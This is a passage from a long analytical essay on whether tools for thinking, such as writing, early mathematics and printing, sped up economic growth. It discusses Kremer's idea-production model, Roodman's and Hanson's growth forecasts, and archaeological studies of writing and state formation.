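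The finds are evidence against a sudden revolution, but they are hard to reconcile with his own fit. With a = 2.4, farming would have had a negligible effect on total growth until a few thousand years before 5000 BC. A rise lasting tens of thousands of years requires a value of a close to the one he found for industry. The post's account therefore implies a more gradual farming transition than the paper's estimate.

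Yudkowsky objected that grouping the first humans, farming, industry and AI together as one kind of event already assumes most of the conclusion. Hanson allowed that a pattern may fail when its underlying causes change, and in their debate he put the chance that the series would not continue roughly as before at between a quarter and a half. He also remarks in the paper that a correct forecast made before farming or industry would have sounded just as fantastic as his does. That is a good reason not to dismiss a doubling time of weeks because it sounds strange, but it is not evidence that the forecast is right.

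A deeper problem is that the curves describe growth without explaining its causes. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, points out that, read literally, they imply that every later regime was already growing unseen among our ape-like ancestors two million years ago. This is absurd, because the curve that doubles every 15 years, traced back from 1903, is below one person's yearly output until the early fifteenth century.

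Hanson suggests that a faster regime may become possible only when the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology, or that a larger economy simply has more chances to discover one. His view therefore does not depend on the literal reading. This explanation would account for why farming and industry began when they did. It would also mean that writing could have brought industry closer by helping farming societies become larger and denser, without changing the rate at which they grew. But it makes the size of the economy the main cause of each speedup, which makes it less clear why growth should speed up in rare jumps instead of continuously.

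## The view that growth speeds up because more people find more ideas

If a larger economy brings on the next speed-up, as Hanson suggests, growth might have sped up gradually as the economy grew, rather than in rare jumps. Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) models this possibility and tests it on a million years of population estimates. The model starts from the fact that ideas are nonrival, meaning that any number of people can use one at the same time. A village that lends out its only ox can't plough, but it can teach others to yoke an ox and still know how to do it. Finding an idea takes the same effort however many people use it. A larger population has more potential inventors, and everyone benefits from what they find.

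Better technology also produces more food, and in a Malthusian economy more food means more people, who find more ideas. Writing and printing affect growth in this model only if they make each person better at finding ideas, so the model is useful for working out how a better tool for thinking could affect growth.

### The idea production function

The model's central equation gives the rate at which technology improves:

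dA/dt = θ L^λ A^φ

Here A is the level of technology and L is the number of people looking for ideas. θ (theta) measures how good those people are at finding ideas with the tools and methods they have, so a better tool for thinking raises θ. λ (lambda) describes what happens when more people search. If it is 1, twice as many people find twice as many ideas. It is below 1 if they duplicate each other's work, and above 1 if they gain from specialising and talking to one another. φ (phi) describes how existing ideas affect the search for new ones. It is positive if each discovery helps with the next, and negative if people find the easy ideas first and the rest are harder to find.

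Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology:

growth of A = θ L^λ / A^(1−φ)

When λ is 1, research productivity is θ / A^(1−φ). If φ is below 1, the denominator grows as technology improves, so research productivity can fall even though researchers are as capable as ever.

### How the loop speeds up growth

Kremer treats everyone as a potential inventor, so L is also the whole population. With a fixed amount of land, output is

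Y = A L^(1−s)

where s is land's share of output. Income per person is A / L^s, which falls as more people crowd onto the land. In a Malthusian economy the population grows until income is back at the subsistence level, y, so A = y L^s. If land's share is one third, a 1% improvement in technology supports 3% more people. Substituting for A in the growth equation gives

growth of L = (θ/s) × y^−(1−φ) × L^(λ − s(1−φ))

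Since income per person stays at y, total output grows at this rate too. If the exponent on L is positive, growth speeds up as the population rises, and the equation has both population and output reaching infinity at a finite date. If the exponent is zero, growth is steady, and if it is negative, growth slows.

In Kremer's simplest version, λ and φ are both 1, so the exponent is 1 and the growth rate is proportional to population. Each doubling then takes half as long as the one before. If five million people take 2,000 years to double, the next doubling takes 1,000 years and the one after that takes 500. The population in the model therefore becomes infinite after 4,000 years.

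The population estimates follow this pattern surprisingly well until the 1960s. The last column of this table, calculated from Kremer's figures, would be constant if growth were exactly proportional to population.

| Year | World population | Yearly growth in the period that followed | Percentage points of growth per billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC | 4 million | 0.0045% | 1.1 |
| AD 1 | 170 million | 0.056% | 0.3 |
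| 1500 | 425 million | 0.25% | 0.6 |
| 1800 | 900 million | 0.58% | 0.6 |
| 1960 | 3.0 billion | 2.0% | 0.7 |
| 1980 | 4.5 billion | 1.8% | 0.4 |

Between 10,000 BC and 1960, world population grew about 750-fold and its growth rate rose about 450-fold. In Kremer's regression on 37 periods, each extra billion people was associated with annual population growth about half a percentage point higher. The estimated effect is twice as large when he uses only 11 evenly spaced dates, so its size is less certain than its direction.

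Kremer also considered whether existing knowledge could speed up the growth of knowledge regardless of population size, which would be an extreme form of the information-first view. If λ were zero, φ would have to be about 4 to match the historical record. But then the doubling of technology after the Second World War would have made technology grow eight times as fast, and nothing like that happened.

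His other test compares societies that had no contact with each other, such as the Old World, the Americas and Australia before European voyages. Those with more land, and so probably more people at the start, later had faster technological change. This supports the model, but the test covers only a handful of cases, and a larger landmass also has more plants and animals to domesticate. The comparison works only for isolated societies because ideas spread through contact. Kremer notes that Belgium has far fewer people than Zaire but is richer, because it can use ideas from everywhere.

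### What a better tool does to a modern economy

People in rich countries do not have more children when technology improves, so the number of researchers no longer follows from the level of technology. Suppose instead that research effort grows at a fixed rate, n. Technology can grow steadily only if the top and bottom of the growth equation rise at the same pace, which requires

long-run growth of A = λn / (1−φ)

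This formula does not contain θ. In such an economy a one-time improvement in people's ability to find ideas cannot change the long-run growth rate, however large it is. It does raise the level of technology. Jones gives the long-run level as

A = (θ L^λ / g)^(1/(1−φ))

where g is the long-run growth rate. Doubling θ therefore multiplies technology by 2^(1/(1−φ)), and the size of the gain depends on how fast ideas get harder to find.

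The main evidence on that comes from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017). *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* calculates research productivity by dividing American TFP growth in each decade by research effort, measured as spending on research and other intellectual property divided by the earnings of highly educated workers. Since the 1930s, research effort had risen 23-fold while TFP growth had slowed a little, so research productivity had fallen 41-fold, halving about every 13 years. Comparing this fall with the growth of TFP gives a 1−φ of 3.4, if λ is 1. Roodman quotes 3.1 from the version published in the *American Economic Review* in 2020, so 3 is a fair round number.

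Suppose 1−φ is 3 and technology is growing at 1% a year when a new tool doubles θ. The numerator of the growth equation doubles, and growth jumps to 2%. But each 1% that technology gains on its old path raises the denominator by about 3%. Once technology is 26% above that path, the denominator is twice what it would have been (1.26³ ≈ 2), and growth is back to 1%.

| Years after θ doubles | Growth of technology | Lead over the old path |
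|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | none |
| 14 | 1.5% | 10% |
| 50 | 1.1% | 21% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 25% |
| Long run | 1.0% | 26% |

The gain is a level effect, and half of the extra growth disappears within 14 years. Bloom and colleagues write that the United States has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growth constant. A tool that doubled θ would save the country one such doubling.

The 26% gain is sensitive to the estimate of 1−φ. For computer chips, which improved by about 35% a year, Bloom and colleagues find a value of only 0.2, so doubling θ would eventually multiply chip density by 32. Their highest value, 7.2 for corn yields, gives a gain of 10%. Kremer's estimate for the whole economy is 0.6, which would make the gain more than threefold. He assumed that the number of researchers grew only as fast as the population, at about 1% a year, whereas Bloom and colleagues find that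 research effort grew at more than 4%. Their measure fits the equation better. If researchers often duplicate one another's work, so that λ is 0.5, Bloom and colleagues' data imply a 1−φ of about 1.5 and a gain of 59%.

Research productivity may also have fallen for reasons other than ideas getting harder to find. Bloom and colleagues mention that large firms may now spend more on defending their market position. If so, Bloom and colleagues overstate how much harder ideas have become to find, and a better tool would be worth more than 26%. Research could also look less productive only because it is spread over more products. To address this, they studied individual crops, chips and firms, and research productivity fell in nearly every case. The exceptions include some cancer research, where it rose from 1975 to the mid-1980s before falling.

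Level effects, which raise income without permanently raising its growth rate, can still account for most growth for a long time. American income per person has grown 2% a year since the 1950s. Jones attributes only about 0.3 percentage points of that to population growth, the one source that could last indefinitely in his model, and another 0.7 points to the rising share of people doing research. A tool that raised output by a quarter over a few generations would matter a great deal to the people living then.

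A tool could change the long-run rate in two other ways. If it kept improving so that θ rose by 3% every year indefinitely, technology would grow one percentage point faster. A single invention that everyone adopts is not enough. The tool might also raise φ by making old ideas more useful for finding new ones, as good libraries and indexes might. Raising φ from −2 to −1 would make long-run growth 50% faster. But the estimate of −2 comes from a period that already had research libraries, abstracting services and, later, databases, so any such help was too weak to stop research productivity from falling.

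### The same tool in a farming economy

In a Malthusian economy with λ at 1, 1−φ at 3 and land's share at one third, the exponent on population is 1 − (1/3 × 3), which is zero. The growth equation becomes

growth of L = 3θ / y³

Population no longer appears on the right-hand side, and subsistence income is constant. Doubling θ doubles the growth rate permanently, so a farming economy that had been doubling every 900 years would instead double every 450 years.

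In both economies, a 1% gain in technology makes the next gain 3% harder to find. In the farming economy, the gain also feeds 3% more people, who find 3% more ideas, so the two effects cancel and growth does not slow. In the modern economy, nothing increases the number of researchers to compensate.

A growth effect can take a long time to overtake a level effect. The farming economy takes 900 years to build a 26% lead in technology over its old path, which is the most the modern economy ever gains. The farming economy's lead keeps growing and reaches 100% at 2,700 years.

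The exact cancellation depends on land's share. Kremer thinks one third is a generous estimate, because landlords in sharecropping usually take less than half the crop and even very poor economies do some work outside farming. If the share were one tenth, the exponent would be 0.7 and growth would speed up even without new tools. DeLong's assumption that population grows only twice as fast as technology implies a share of one half and an exponent of −0.5. Doubling θ would then have only a level effect, but growth would take about 1,300 years to fall back to its earlier rate. With a share of one third and the slightly higher 1−φ of 3.4, it would take about 4,900 years. Nobody could use ancient population estimates to tell such slow fading from a permanent change.

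This makes the farming age a better period than the present for studying the effect of a tool for thinking. If writing had doubled people's ability to find useful ideas, the population should have grown about twice as fast for a thousand years or more.

The calculation also creates a problem for Kremer, because at the values that fit modern research, his loop gives a farming economy a steady growth rate instead of an accelerating one. Growth accelerates in his model only if ideas are easier to find than Bloom and colleagues estimate, or if land matters less than he assumes. If neither is true, something else must have sped up growth. A rise in θ is one candidate, but going from the hunters' growth rate to the farmers' by this route alone would require people to become about 250 times better at finding ideas.

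### Forecasts of infinite output

In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues found that a hyperbola closely fitted two thousand years of population estimates. Extending the curve, they predicted that the world's population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026, though Kremer assumes they were joking. The population soon stopped following their curve. Its growth peaked at about 2% a year in the 1960s and had fallen to about 1% by 2020, mainly because of the demographic transition, the shift from large families to small ones as countries grow richer. Women worldwide had about five children each in the early 1950s and about two and a half by the late 2010s.

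Output did not depart from its curve as clearly as population did, because income per person went on rising. Roodman therefore applied the idea to gross world product, in a paper that he wrote in June 2020 and posted as a preprint in May 2026. His model is

growth rate of output = c Y^B + δ + random shocks

where c is a constant, Y is output and δ allows for the loss of things that wear out or that people forget. B is the scale effect, which measures how strongly growth responds to the size of the economy. If B is zero, growth is exponential, and any positive value leads to infinity. Earlier researchers drew a smooth curve and treated history's departures from it as errors. In Roodman's model a shock changes everything that follows, as an epidemic might if it delayed an invention by a thousand years.

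Using data starting in 10,000 BC, he estimates B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Each doubling of the economy would therefore raise its growth rate by about 46%. Most of the observations fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the fitted model's predictions. In his simulations from 2019 onward, half of the paths reach infinite output by 2047, and the chance that output never becomes infinite is practically zero.

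Roodman takes the prediction of infinite output as a sign that the model leaves out something that will matter, such as the limited energy that the Earth receives from the sun. When he adds a natural resource that production uses up, the simulated economy takes off and then collapses to nothing. He concludes that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest, and that this instability could lead to much faster growth or to disaster.

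He tested how much the date depends on poor data. Raising or lowering the ancient figures by the full width of their estimated error moves the median only to 2043 or 2050. The recent data matter more. With the series cut off in 2000, the median year was 2031, so adding nineteen more years of ordinary growth moved it sixteen years later. With De Long's figures up to 2000, it was 2022, which has already passed. Output doubled between 2000 and 2019, and by the model's estimate growth should have become nearly 50% faster. But the 3.1% growth forecast for 2026 is below the 2000–2019 average.

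The model's errors also come in runs, although they should be random. Output is higher than predicted in 1820, 1870 and 1913, and falls further and further below the predictions after 1960. When fitted to income per person instead of total output, the model does much worse, and its typical simulated path reaches infinity before 6600 BC. The estimate of B is good evidence that larger economies have tended to grow faster over the past twelve thousand years, but the 2047 projection deserves little weight.

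### Whether growth sped up before 1500

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity*, Ben Garfinkel examined the evidence behind Kremer's claim and found very little to support steady acceleration. Growth rose in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but he argues that the earlier data cannot show whether this continued a long trend or was a single change from one steady rate to another. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC all go back to one speculative paragraph in an older book.

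The early evidence for acceleration depends heavily on the population estimate for AD 1. In Kremer's figures, the population doubled about every 1,850 years from 10,000 BC to AD 1 and about every 1,130 years from then until 1500, so growth appears to have sped up. Those figures put the population in AD 1 at 170 million. If it was 50% higher, at 255 million, the doubling times become about 1,670 and 2,030 years, and growth slowed down. An error of that size is quite possible, since Roodman uses an uncertainty range of 75% in either direction for that date.

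Garfinkel also makes two objections to the model. First, it may no longer predict acceleration under recent estimates of how fast ideas get harder to find, as the calculation with land's share at one third illustrates. Second, he thinks Kremer overstates the role of invention. Much of the growth in farming societies probably came from clearing land, spreading existing crops and acquiring more draught animals, none of which requires a new idea. If that is right, even a large rise in θ would have had only a modest effect on ancient growth.

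Roodman replied in the discussion under the post that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether growth was exactly proportional to size, meaning a B of 1. Any positive B leads to the same explosive path, and Roodman's own estimate is only about 0.5. Garfinkel's fit to population data before 1700 gave a range for B of roughly −0.2 to 0.5, so those data are consistent with both steady growth and considerable acceleration. Roodman accepted that growth may well have sped up in episodes. His model, fitted only to data up to 1700, gave about a one in ten chance of output reaching its 1820 level by that year. But he did not find episodes reassuring, because Hanson's version of history also has them and predicts an even sharper speed-up.

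In the same discussion, the AI researcher Paul Christiano agreed with Garfinkel that the figures for AD 1 are too noisy to use. But he argued that the data after 1500, which are the most reliable, show growth rising gradually, and that a sequence of three steady rates fits them badly. Garfinkel replied that a change of regime spread over several centuries would also look gradual in world totals. He's right, so the data since 1500 can't settle the question either.

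Continuous acceleration is the simpler hypothesis, but the data from before 1500 neither support nor refute it. The argument from modern research favours Garfinkel's view, but only if ideas got harder to find as quickly in 3000 BC as they do now. Roodman doubts that they did. His long-run estimate implies that returns to spending on new technology have been roughly constant over twelve thousand years, even if they have fallen in the past fifty.

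### What ended the acceleration

Kremer's model can explain why population growth slowed without assuming any change in how people find ideas. The simple version assumes that population catches up with technology at once, but families can only have so many children. As technology improves faster, population falls behind, and income per person begins to rise. Kremer also assumes that births increase with income while people are poor and decrease once they are fairly rich. Population growth therefore rises for a long time, peaks and falls. If φ is below 1, technology eventually settles into steady growth.

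In 2000, the economists Oded Galor and David Weil developed a fuller account of why richer families have fewer children. It is part of what Galor calls unified growth theory, which tries to explain the Malthusian age, the Industrial Revolution and the demographic transition with one set of equations. In the theory's early stage, as in Kremer's, a larger population makes technology improve slightly faster, and the gains go into feeding more people. Technology changes so slowly that children can learn what they need from their parents, so there is little reason to pay for schooling.

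The switch comes when technology changes fast enough for schooling to be worthwhile. A child who can read and calculate copes better with new methods, so parents begin to spend more on each child. For a while, rising incomes let them have more children as well. Later they choose to have fewer children and educate them more. Educated workers improve technology faster, which raises the return to education again. Income per person then keeps rising while the population grows slowly.

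In this theory the speed of technological change triggers the switch, so a tool for thinking could have an effect that the idea production function alone does not capture. A rise in θ that only doubled a farming economy's slow growth might be enough to push it past the point where schooling becomes worthwhile, and the resulting change would be far larger than the tool's direct effect. The tool would then have started a new regime, but only in a society already close to the threshold, and the same tool could have had very little effect two thousand years earlier.

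Roodman grants that richer theories like this one explain the Industrial Revolution and the steady growth of recent decades better than his own model does. But economists already knew about these events when they built the theories, and chose equations that would reproduce them. The world as a whole has gone through this transition only once, so fitting it is a weak test. A better test would compare countries that went through it at different times.

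In both Kremer's and Galor's accounts, the loop broke when higher output stopped leading to more births. The number of researchers now grows only as fast as population and research budgets allow, so a one-time improvement in their tools raises the level of output but not its long-run growth rate. Machines that did research themselves would restore the loop, because an economy can build more of them as its output grows.

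## Writing and early mathematics: cause or product of large societies

Writing came too late to have started the farming regime, though it could still have sped it up or prepared the way for the next one. Shin, Price and colleagues (2020), in *Scale and information-processing thresholds in Holocene social evolution*, count about a dozen regions where people took up farming independently, and in many of them the population then grew rapidly. Only five or six regions invented writing. In the Middle East, people had farmed for about 5,000 years before the first known state formed around 3500 BC at Uruk, in what is now southern Iraq. The earliest written documents, clay tablets from the same city, date from about 3300 BC. If writing had made people much better at finding ideas, the farming population should have grown faster for a thousand years or more afterwards.

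Elsewhere, too, farming usually came first, then states, then writing. *State History and Economic Development* (Borcan, Olsson and Putterman, 2014) dates the first state in 159 present-day countries and compares it with the first writing in 143 of them. States came first in 80 countries and writing in 63. Many of the 63 probably borrowed a script from a neighbour before they had a state, so the six places where both probably arose with little outside influence are more informative. States came first in Mesopotamia, China, the Indus Valley and the Andes, while writing came first in Egypt and Mexico, by about two centuries.

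These dates are rough. Borcan and colleagues put writing at least 500 years after the state in all four places where the state came first, but their date for the first state in Iraq is only two centuries before the Uruk tablets. An error of that size could reverse the order in Egypt or Mexico. Their statistical results are better evidence. Where the state formed 1,000 years earlier, writing tended to appear about 700 years earlier, and once they controlled for geography, the date of farming no longer predicted the date of writing. Something states did seems to have created the need for written records.

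### From tokens to place value

Hall counts the forerunners of writing as information technologies, and they are well documented in the Middle East. Farmers there kept count with small clay tokens, each representing a quantity of some good, and the archaeologist Denise Schmandt-Besserat argued that the clay tablet developed from them. The newsletter Adjacent Possible describes her theory as starting from a simple counting system of the Neolithic, the age of the first farming villages. *Writing and the State*, by Benati, Carugati and Leon-Ablan, describes the steps from tokens to writing. Place-value numerals came later.

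| Record | When | What it allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Loose clay tokens | From the age of the first farming villages | Counting goods and checking the count later |
| Tokens sealed inside a clay ball | Shortly before 3300 BC | Proof that nobody had changed the count |
| Tablets with number marks, often with a sign for the goods | Shortly before 3300 BC | A record of quantities without any tokens |
| First true writing | From about 3300 BC | Lists of people and goods, and many transactions in one document |
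| Place-value numerals | By about 2000 BC | Multiplying and dividing numbers of any size |

A heap of forty tokens can represent forty sheep, but it can't show who owes them or when they are due. Once the number, the goods and the debtor each have a sign, a scribe can put many entries on one tablet, add them up and work out what the storehouse should hold next year. According to Benati and colleagues, early scribes calculated future debts and changes in herd size. They also classified dependent workers by sex and age, as they did livestock.

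In the first Uruk numerals, scribes had separate signs for one, ten, sixty and larger units, and repeated each sign as many times as needed. This made adding easy but multiplying slow. In the later place-value system, which used base 60, a sign's value depended on its position, just as the 2 in 25 means twenty. Suppose 125 workers each receive 25 litres of barley. In base 60, 125 is 2 sixties and 5 units. The scribe multiplies 25 by 5 to get 125, or 2 sixties and 5, and then 25 by 2 to get 50 sixties. The total is 52 sixties and 5, or 3,125 litres. Each step multiplies two numbers below 60, so a scribe could look up each product in a table, and the same tables worked for herds, fields and wages of any size.

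Tokens show that people were counting early enough for it to have helped cause large societies, but they provide little evidence that it did. Farmers used tokens across the whole region, including in places that later developed very differently. The towns of northern Mesopotamia, which relied on rain, had tokens and seals. After about 3100 BC they shrank to villages that still managed their stores with the same tools, while the irrigated cities of the south grew. People also used tokens to count stored crops and animals, which they had in quantity only because they already farmed.

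The Mesopotamian evidence supports Hanson's point that few people could write. Benati and colleagues note that only palace officials could read, and even fewer people could write, until merchants began keeping private archives after 2000 BC. If everyone is equally likely to have a useful idea, a tool that doubles the inventiveness of one person in a hundred raises the supply of ideas by only 1%. The effect could be much larger if a few specialists found most of the ideas, as Yudkowsky supposed. But Hanson's other objection, that scribes wrote little of use to farmers, would still apply.

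### Size first, then records

The information-first account would be easier to defend if societies had improved their records before they grew. Shin and colleagues examined this with the Seshat Global History Databank, which records, century by century, what historians and archaeologists know about past societies. Their data covered 285 polities, meaning politically independent societies of any size, in 30 regions from the Neolithic to just before industrialisation. An earlier study led by Peter Turchin had condensed 51 variables into nine measures. Four concern size (population, territory, the population of the capital and the number of levels in the hierarchy), and the others are government, infrastructure, writing, texts and money.

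Principal component analysis replaces many related measures with a few weighted sums. The first component is the sum that varies most across polities, and the second is the sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first. In the Seshat data, the first accounts for 77% of the variation and rises with all nine measures, so it serves as a general score of social complexity. The second accounts for only 6%. Writing, texts and money raise it (with weights of 0.31, 0.24 and 0.28), while territory, capital and population lower it (−0.35, −0.27 and −0.25). Among polities of similar complexity, those with higher second scores have better records and money relative to their size.

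Turchin's team had concentrated on the first component and concluded that all aspects of complexity grow together. Shin and colleagues plotted the average second score against the first and found that it falls, then rises, then falls again. Societies grow mainly in size until their first score reaches about −2.5, which Shin and colleagues call the Scale Threshold. They then mainly improve their writing, texts and money until a score of about −0.5, the Information Threshold, after which size grows faster again. Upper Egypt was near the Scale Threshold around 3600 BC, and Susiana, in western Iran, was near the Information Threshold around 3000 BC.

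In Japan's Kansai region, the score rose from −0.57 in AD 400 to 0.20 in 500 and 1.64 in 600. By 600 the region had a palace, a national treasury and a script modelled on Chinese, and its dominant clan had expanded its territory considerably since 400. Shin and colleagues presume that the new administration helped the clan expand, but the timing is equally consistent with the clan needing more administration because it was expanding.

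Their general interpretation is that poor records limit a polity's size. A ruler whose officials rely on memory can keep track of only so many villages, and better records remove that limit. On this view, records allow growth, but something else, such as larger harvests or conquest, has to cause it. If records drove growth, some small societies with advanced records should have existed and then expanded, but Shin and colleagues find no small society with sophisticated information processing in their sample. The curve also shows only which traits occur together at each level of complexity, so a third factor, such as growing trade, could have produced the same pattern by raising both size and record-keeping.

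The thresholds are tentative. They concern a component that accounts for 6% of the variation. Shin and colleagues located them by inspecting graphs, without a formal statistical test, and warn that the database is still small. They add that the most complex polities may look alike only because they had reached the top of scales designed for pre-modern societies.

### The Americas and the Inca

The middle stage, in which records improve faster than societies grow, appears in nearly all the Old World regions but not in the Americas. Most societies in the sample's six American regions stayed below the Scale Threshold. Cahokia, a city near present-day St. Louis, came closest around AD 1200, with a score of −2.57. Shin and colleagues suggest that these societies stayed too small to have much need for writing, mainly because they had few animals able to carry people or heavy loads. The sample leaves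 out the Maya, Teotihuacan and the Aztecs, so it provides little evidence about the part of the Americas where writing did develop.

The exception is the Inca empire, the largest in the Americas. It was in the only American region of the sample where domesticated animals, llamas, carried goods. Around AD 1500 its heartland had a first score of 0.02, past the Information Threshold, and a second score of −2.26, meaning the empire was extremely large for its measured record-keeping. The Inca had no script, but they kept accounts in a place-value system on quipus, sets of knotted cords on which a knot's position showed whether it counted units, tens or hundreds.

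The Asante kingdom in West Africa was another large state that never developed writing. So a large state can do without writing, though the quipu suggests that it may need some way to record quantities. That need would not be enough to support the information-first account, because simple ways of recording quantities had existed since the Neolithic, both in places that grew and in places that did not.

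### What writing changed in Mesopotamia

Benati and colleagues looked for the effects of writing where it first appeared. They collected data at fifty-year intervals between 3500 and 2900 BC on 32 polities in Mesopotamia and western Iran, some of which adopted writing. They compared each polity before and after adoption, using a statistical method that removes changes affecting all the polities at the same time. Polities with writing had more and larger government buildings and more signs of an administration with several levels. These results held when they related each polity's buildings and officials to its use of writing fifty years earlier, which allows time for construction.

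They found no effect of writing on coercive capacity, which they measured by fortifications and metal weapons. Both were more common in places that had already used the number tablets that preceded writing. Writing apparently helped rulers administer and build, while their ability to fight developed separately.

The evidence for layers of officials is indirect. It consists of scenes of authority on cylinder seals and images of a bearded "priest-king" on seals and statues, so a city would also score higher just by producing more official art. The sample also favours long-occupied places, because Benati and colleagues chose the excavated sites with the longest histories.

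The more serious difficulty is that local elites chose whether to adopt writing. Benati and colleagues acknowledge that strong administrations may have led to the adoption of writing, rather than the reverse. Because archaeological data do not allow a clean test of cause and effect, they examined how writing spread. Uruk was by far the largest city when its scribes invented writing, which fits the idea that size created the need. But among the other cities, rule by religious elites predicted adoption, while size and distance from Uruk did not. These elites' temples managed land, workers and grain for people who were not their relatives.

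When Benati and colleagues add religious rule to their calculations, writing no longer has an effect on anything except the scenes on seals. They suggest that temple rulers adopted writing, which then strengthened their administration. It is equally possible that temples both put up large buildings and kept accounts, and that writing itself added little. The data cannot separate the two explanations because they cover only 32 sites and most of the writing is in temple cities.

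### Taxes, grain and writing

A much larger comparison also suggests that institutions came before writing. Opie and Atkinson (2025), in *State formation across cultures and the role of grain*, matched 868 cultures to a family tree of the world's languages. They estimated how often a trait such as taxation appeared or disappeared along its branches, and whether the presence of another trait changed that rate. Treating each society as an independent case would have counted the same event many times, because societies with related languages often inherit customs from a common ancestor.

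They tested the political scientist James Scott's argument that early states depended on grain because it is easy to tax. Grain grows above ground, ripens at a predictable time and keeps well, whereas a farmer can leave tubers in the soil until the tax collector has gone. In the model, states emerged only where grain was the main crop, and writing arose only in societies that already collected taxes. States and writing each made the other more likely. Societies with writing became states at about eight times the rate of those without, and states adopted writing at about fifteen times the rate of other societies.

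The claim about taxes depends on only 83 of the 868 cultures, because the rest have no data on taxation. Writing was present in 12 of the 30 cultures that taxed and 5 of the 53 that did not tax. If writing can arise only where people pay taxes, the ancestors of those five must once have had both and later given up taxes. The support for a link between the two traits also weakened, from very strong to strong, when Opie and Atkinson assumed that the ancestors of the ten largest language families had neither.

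David Stasavage, a political scientist, had already reported a statistical link between writing and states in 2021, finding that writing mattered about as much for the origin of states as land suited to cereals. Benati and colleagues object that most of the societies in his data were observed between AD 1800 and 1950, about five thousand years after the first states formed. The objection also applies to Opie and Atkinson, who took their data on writing and taxation from the same sample of 186 societies. They have to infer the order in which writing, taxation and states first appeared from recent societies and the language tree.

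*Bayesian phylogenetic analyses cannot be used to test hypotheses*, a preprint replying to Opie and Atkinson, argues that such methods cannot identify the causes of state formation. One reason for doubt is that societies often copy institutions from neighbours who speak unrelated languages. Japan's first script came from China, for example, but a tree that passes traits only from parent to offspring cannot represent such borrowing. Opie and Atkinson reply that simulations show the method can tolerate realistic amounts of borrowing. But societies have borrowed scripts far more often than they have invented them, so writing is one of the traits for which the assumption of parent-to-offspring inheritance is most doubtful.

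### Farming and military technology

*Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity* (Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2022) compared record-keeping with other explanations for social complexity. It used Seshat data on 373 societies between 9600 BC and AD 1900 to test how well 17 possible causes, in more than 100,000 combinations, predicted a society's size, hierarchy and government a century later. One of the 17 was a measure of information systems based on 13 indicators.

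Their best model contains the productivity of farming, the time since people adopted it, and military technology, above all iron weapons and cavalry. Information systems appeared in the best models for two of the three outcomes, but the effects were too weak to be statistically significant. Models that combined farming with public works, trade, money and information systems, but left out war, fitted much worse. For size, the best model is

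S(next century) = −0.24 + 1.2 S − 0.04 S² + 0.10 Y + 0.00002 T + 0.16 M

where S is size on a scale on which each unit means a tenfold increase, Y is the harvest in tons per hectare, T is the number of years since farming began, and M goes from 0 to 2 as iron and cavalry arrive. The equation has no term for writing. With harvests of one ton per hectare and 4,000 years of farming, size settles at about 4.7 without iron and cavalry and at about 6.1 with them. The published coefficients are rounded, so these figures are approximate, but they imply that military technology made states roughly 25 times larger. The equation also makes this a level effect, because size stops climbing once it reaches the new plateau.

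This doesn't necessarily contradict Shin and colleagues. If good records only remove a limit on growth, they matter for societies that have reached the limit and are still under pressure to grow. A single coefficient for all societies in all centuries could fail to show this effect. Writing might also take longer than a century to have an effect, as farming did. The most common delay between adopting farming and the first state of at least 100,000 square kilometres was two thousand years.

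The evidence that war made societies better organised also has problems. Galor (2026), in *Cultural Adaptation and the Uneven Emergence of Large-Scale Cooperation*, criticises a later study by Turchin that uses the same databank. Historical records over-represent societies that survived their wars, and well-organised societies were probably more willing to fight. Comparing war in one century with organisation in a later one does not solve this, because well-organised societies tend to stay well organised. Galor treats writing and mathematics as products of farming surpluses, which fed a class of people who could spend their time thinking rather than farming.

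Agreement between studies in this field is also weaker evidence than it seems, because many of them use the same data. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, a review of mathematical research on history, lists eight quantitative studies of how complex societies evolved, and six of them use the Seshat databank. If Seshat records writing poorly or misdates it, all six share the error.

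### The missing measure of output

These studies measure the size and organisation of states. None of them measures the growth of output, and either can change without the other. A king who conquers a neighbour of equal size doubles his state's population and territory without adding people or grain to the world. Larger government buildings may mean that the land produced more, or only that officials took a larger share of the same harvest.

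Benati and colleagues quote an estimate that the farming activity recorded in Uruk's accounts grew about tenfold from one phase of early writing to the next. This is the closest thing to an output figure, but scribes may have begun to record fields that people were already farming.

If writing helped states to form and survive, it may have contributed to growth indirectly by raising harvests. Opie and Atkinson find that states took up intensive farming, with irrigation, fertiliser or shorter fallow periods, at about six times the rate of other societies. Nobody has estimated the size of writing's effect on harvests, and states without writing could also have farmed more intensively.

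Extra food in a Malthusian economy leads to a larger population, so regional population could replace the missing output figures. Benati and colleagues have the area of each city, but they use it to explain who adopted writing, and do not test whether cities grew faster afterwards. City area alone would be misleading because southern cities grew partly by drawing people from the surrounding villages. A proper test would compare the total population of town and countryside in places with and without writing over the centuries after 3300 BC.

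## Printing and practical mathematics in Europe

Economists have compared the populations of European cities with and without printing presses, which nobody has done for ancient places with and without writing. Historians know which European cities had a press by 1500 and have population estimates for hundreds of cities from before and after printing arrived.

Johannes Gutenberg set up his press in Mainz, in western Germany, around 1450. His main innovation was a way to cast reusable metal letters that a printer could arrange into a page. The printer arranged the letters once for a whole run, while a scribe had to write out every copy. *New media and competition* (Dittmar and Seabold, 2019), a study of European printing from 1454 to 1600, gives an example of the saving. In 1483 a press paid three florins to set twenty pages of Plato and printed almost 1,000 copies. A good scribe charged one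 florin to write out twenty pages once. On these figures, setting the type cost less than 1/300 as much per copy as writing by hand.

Book prices fell by much less than a factor of 300 because buyers also paid for paper, ink and presswork. Dutch prices fell by about two-thirds between 1450 and 1500, then took another three centuries to halve. English prices seem to have followed a similar path, although Clark found only 32 price quotes from before 1450. Printing methods hardly changed between 1500 and 1800, so prices fell slowly after the initial drop.

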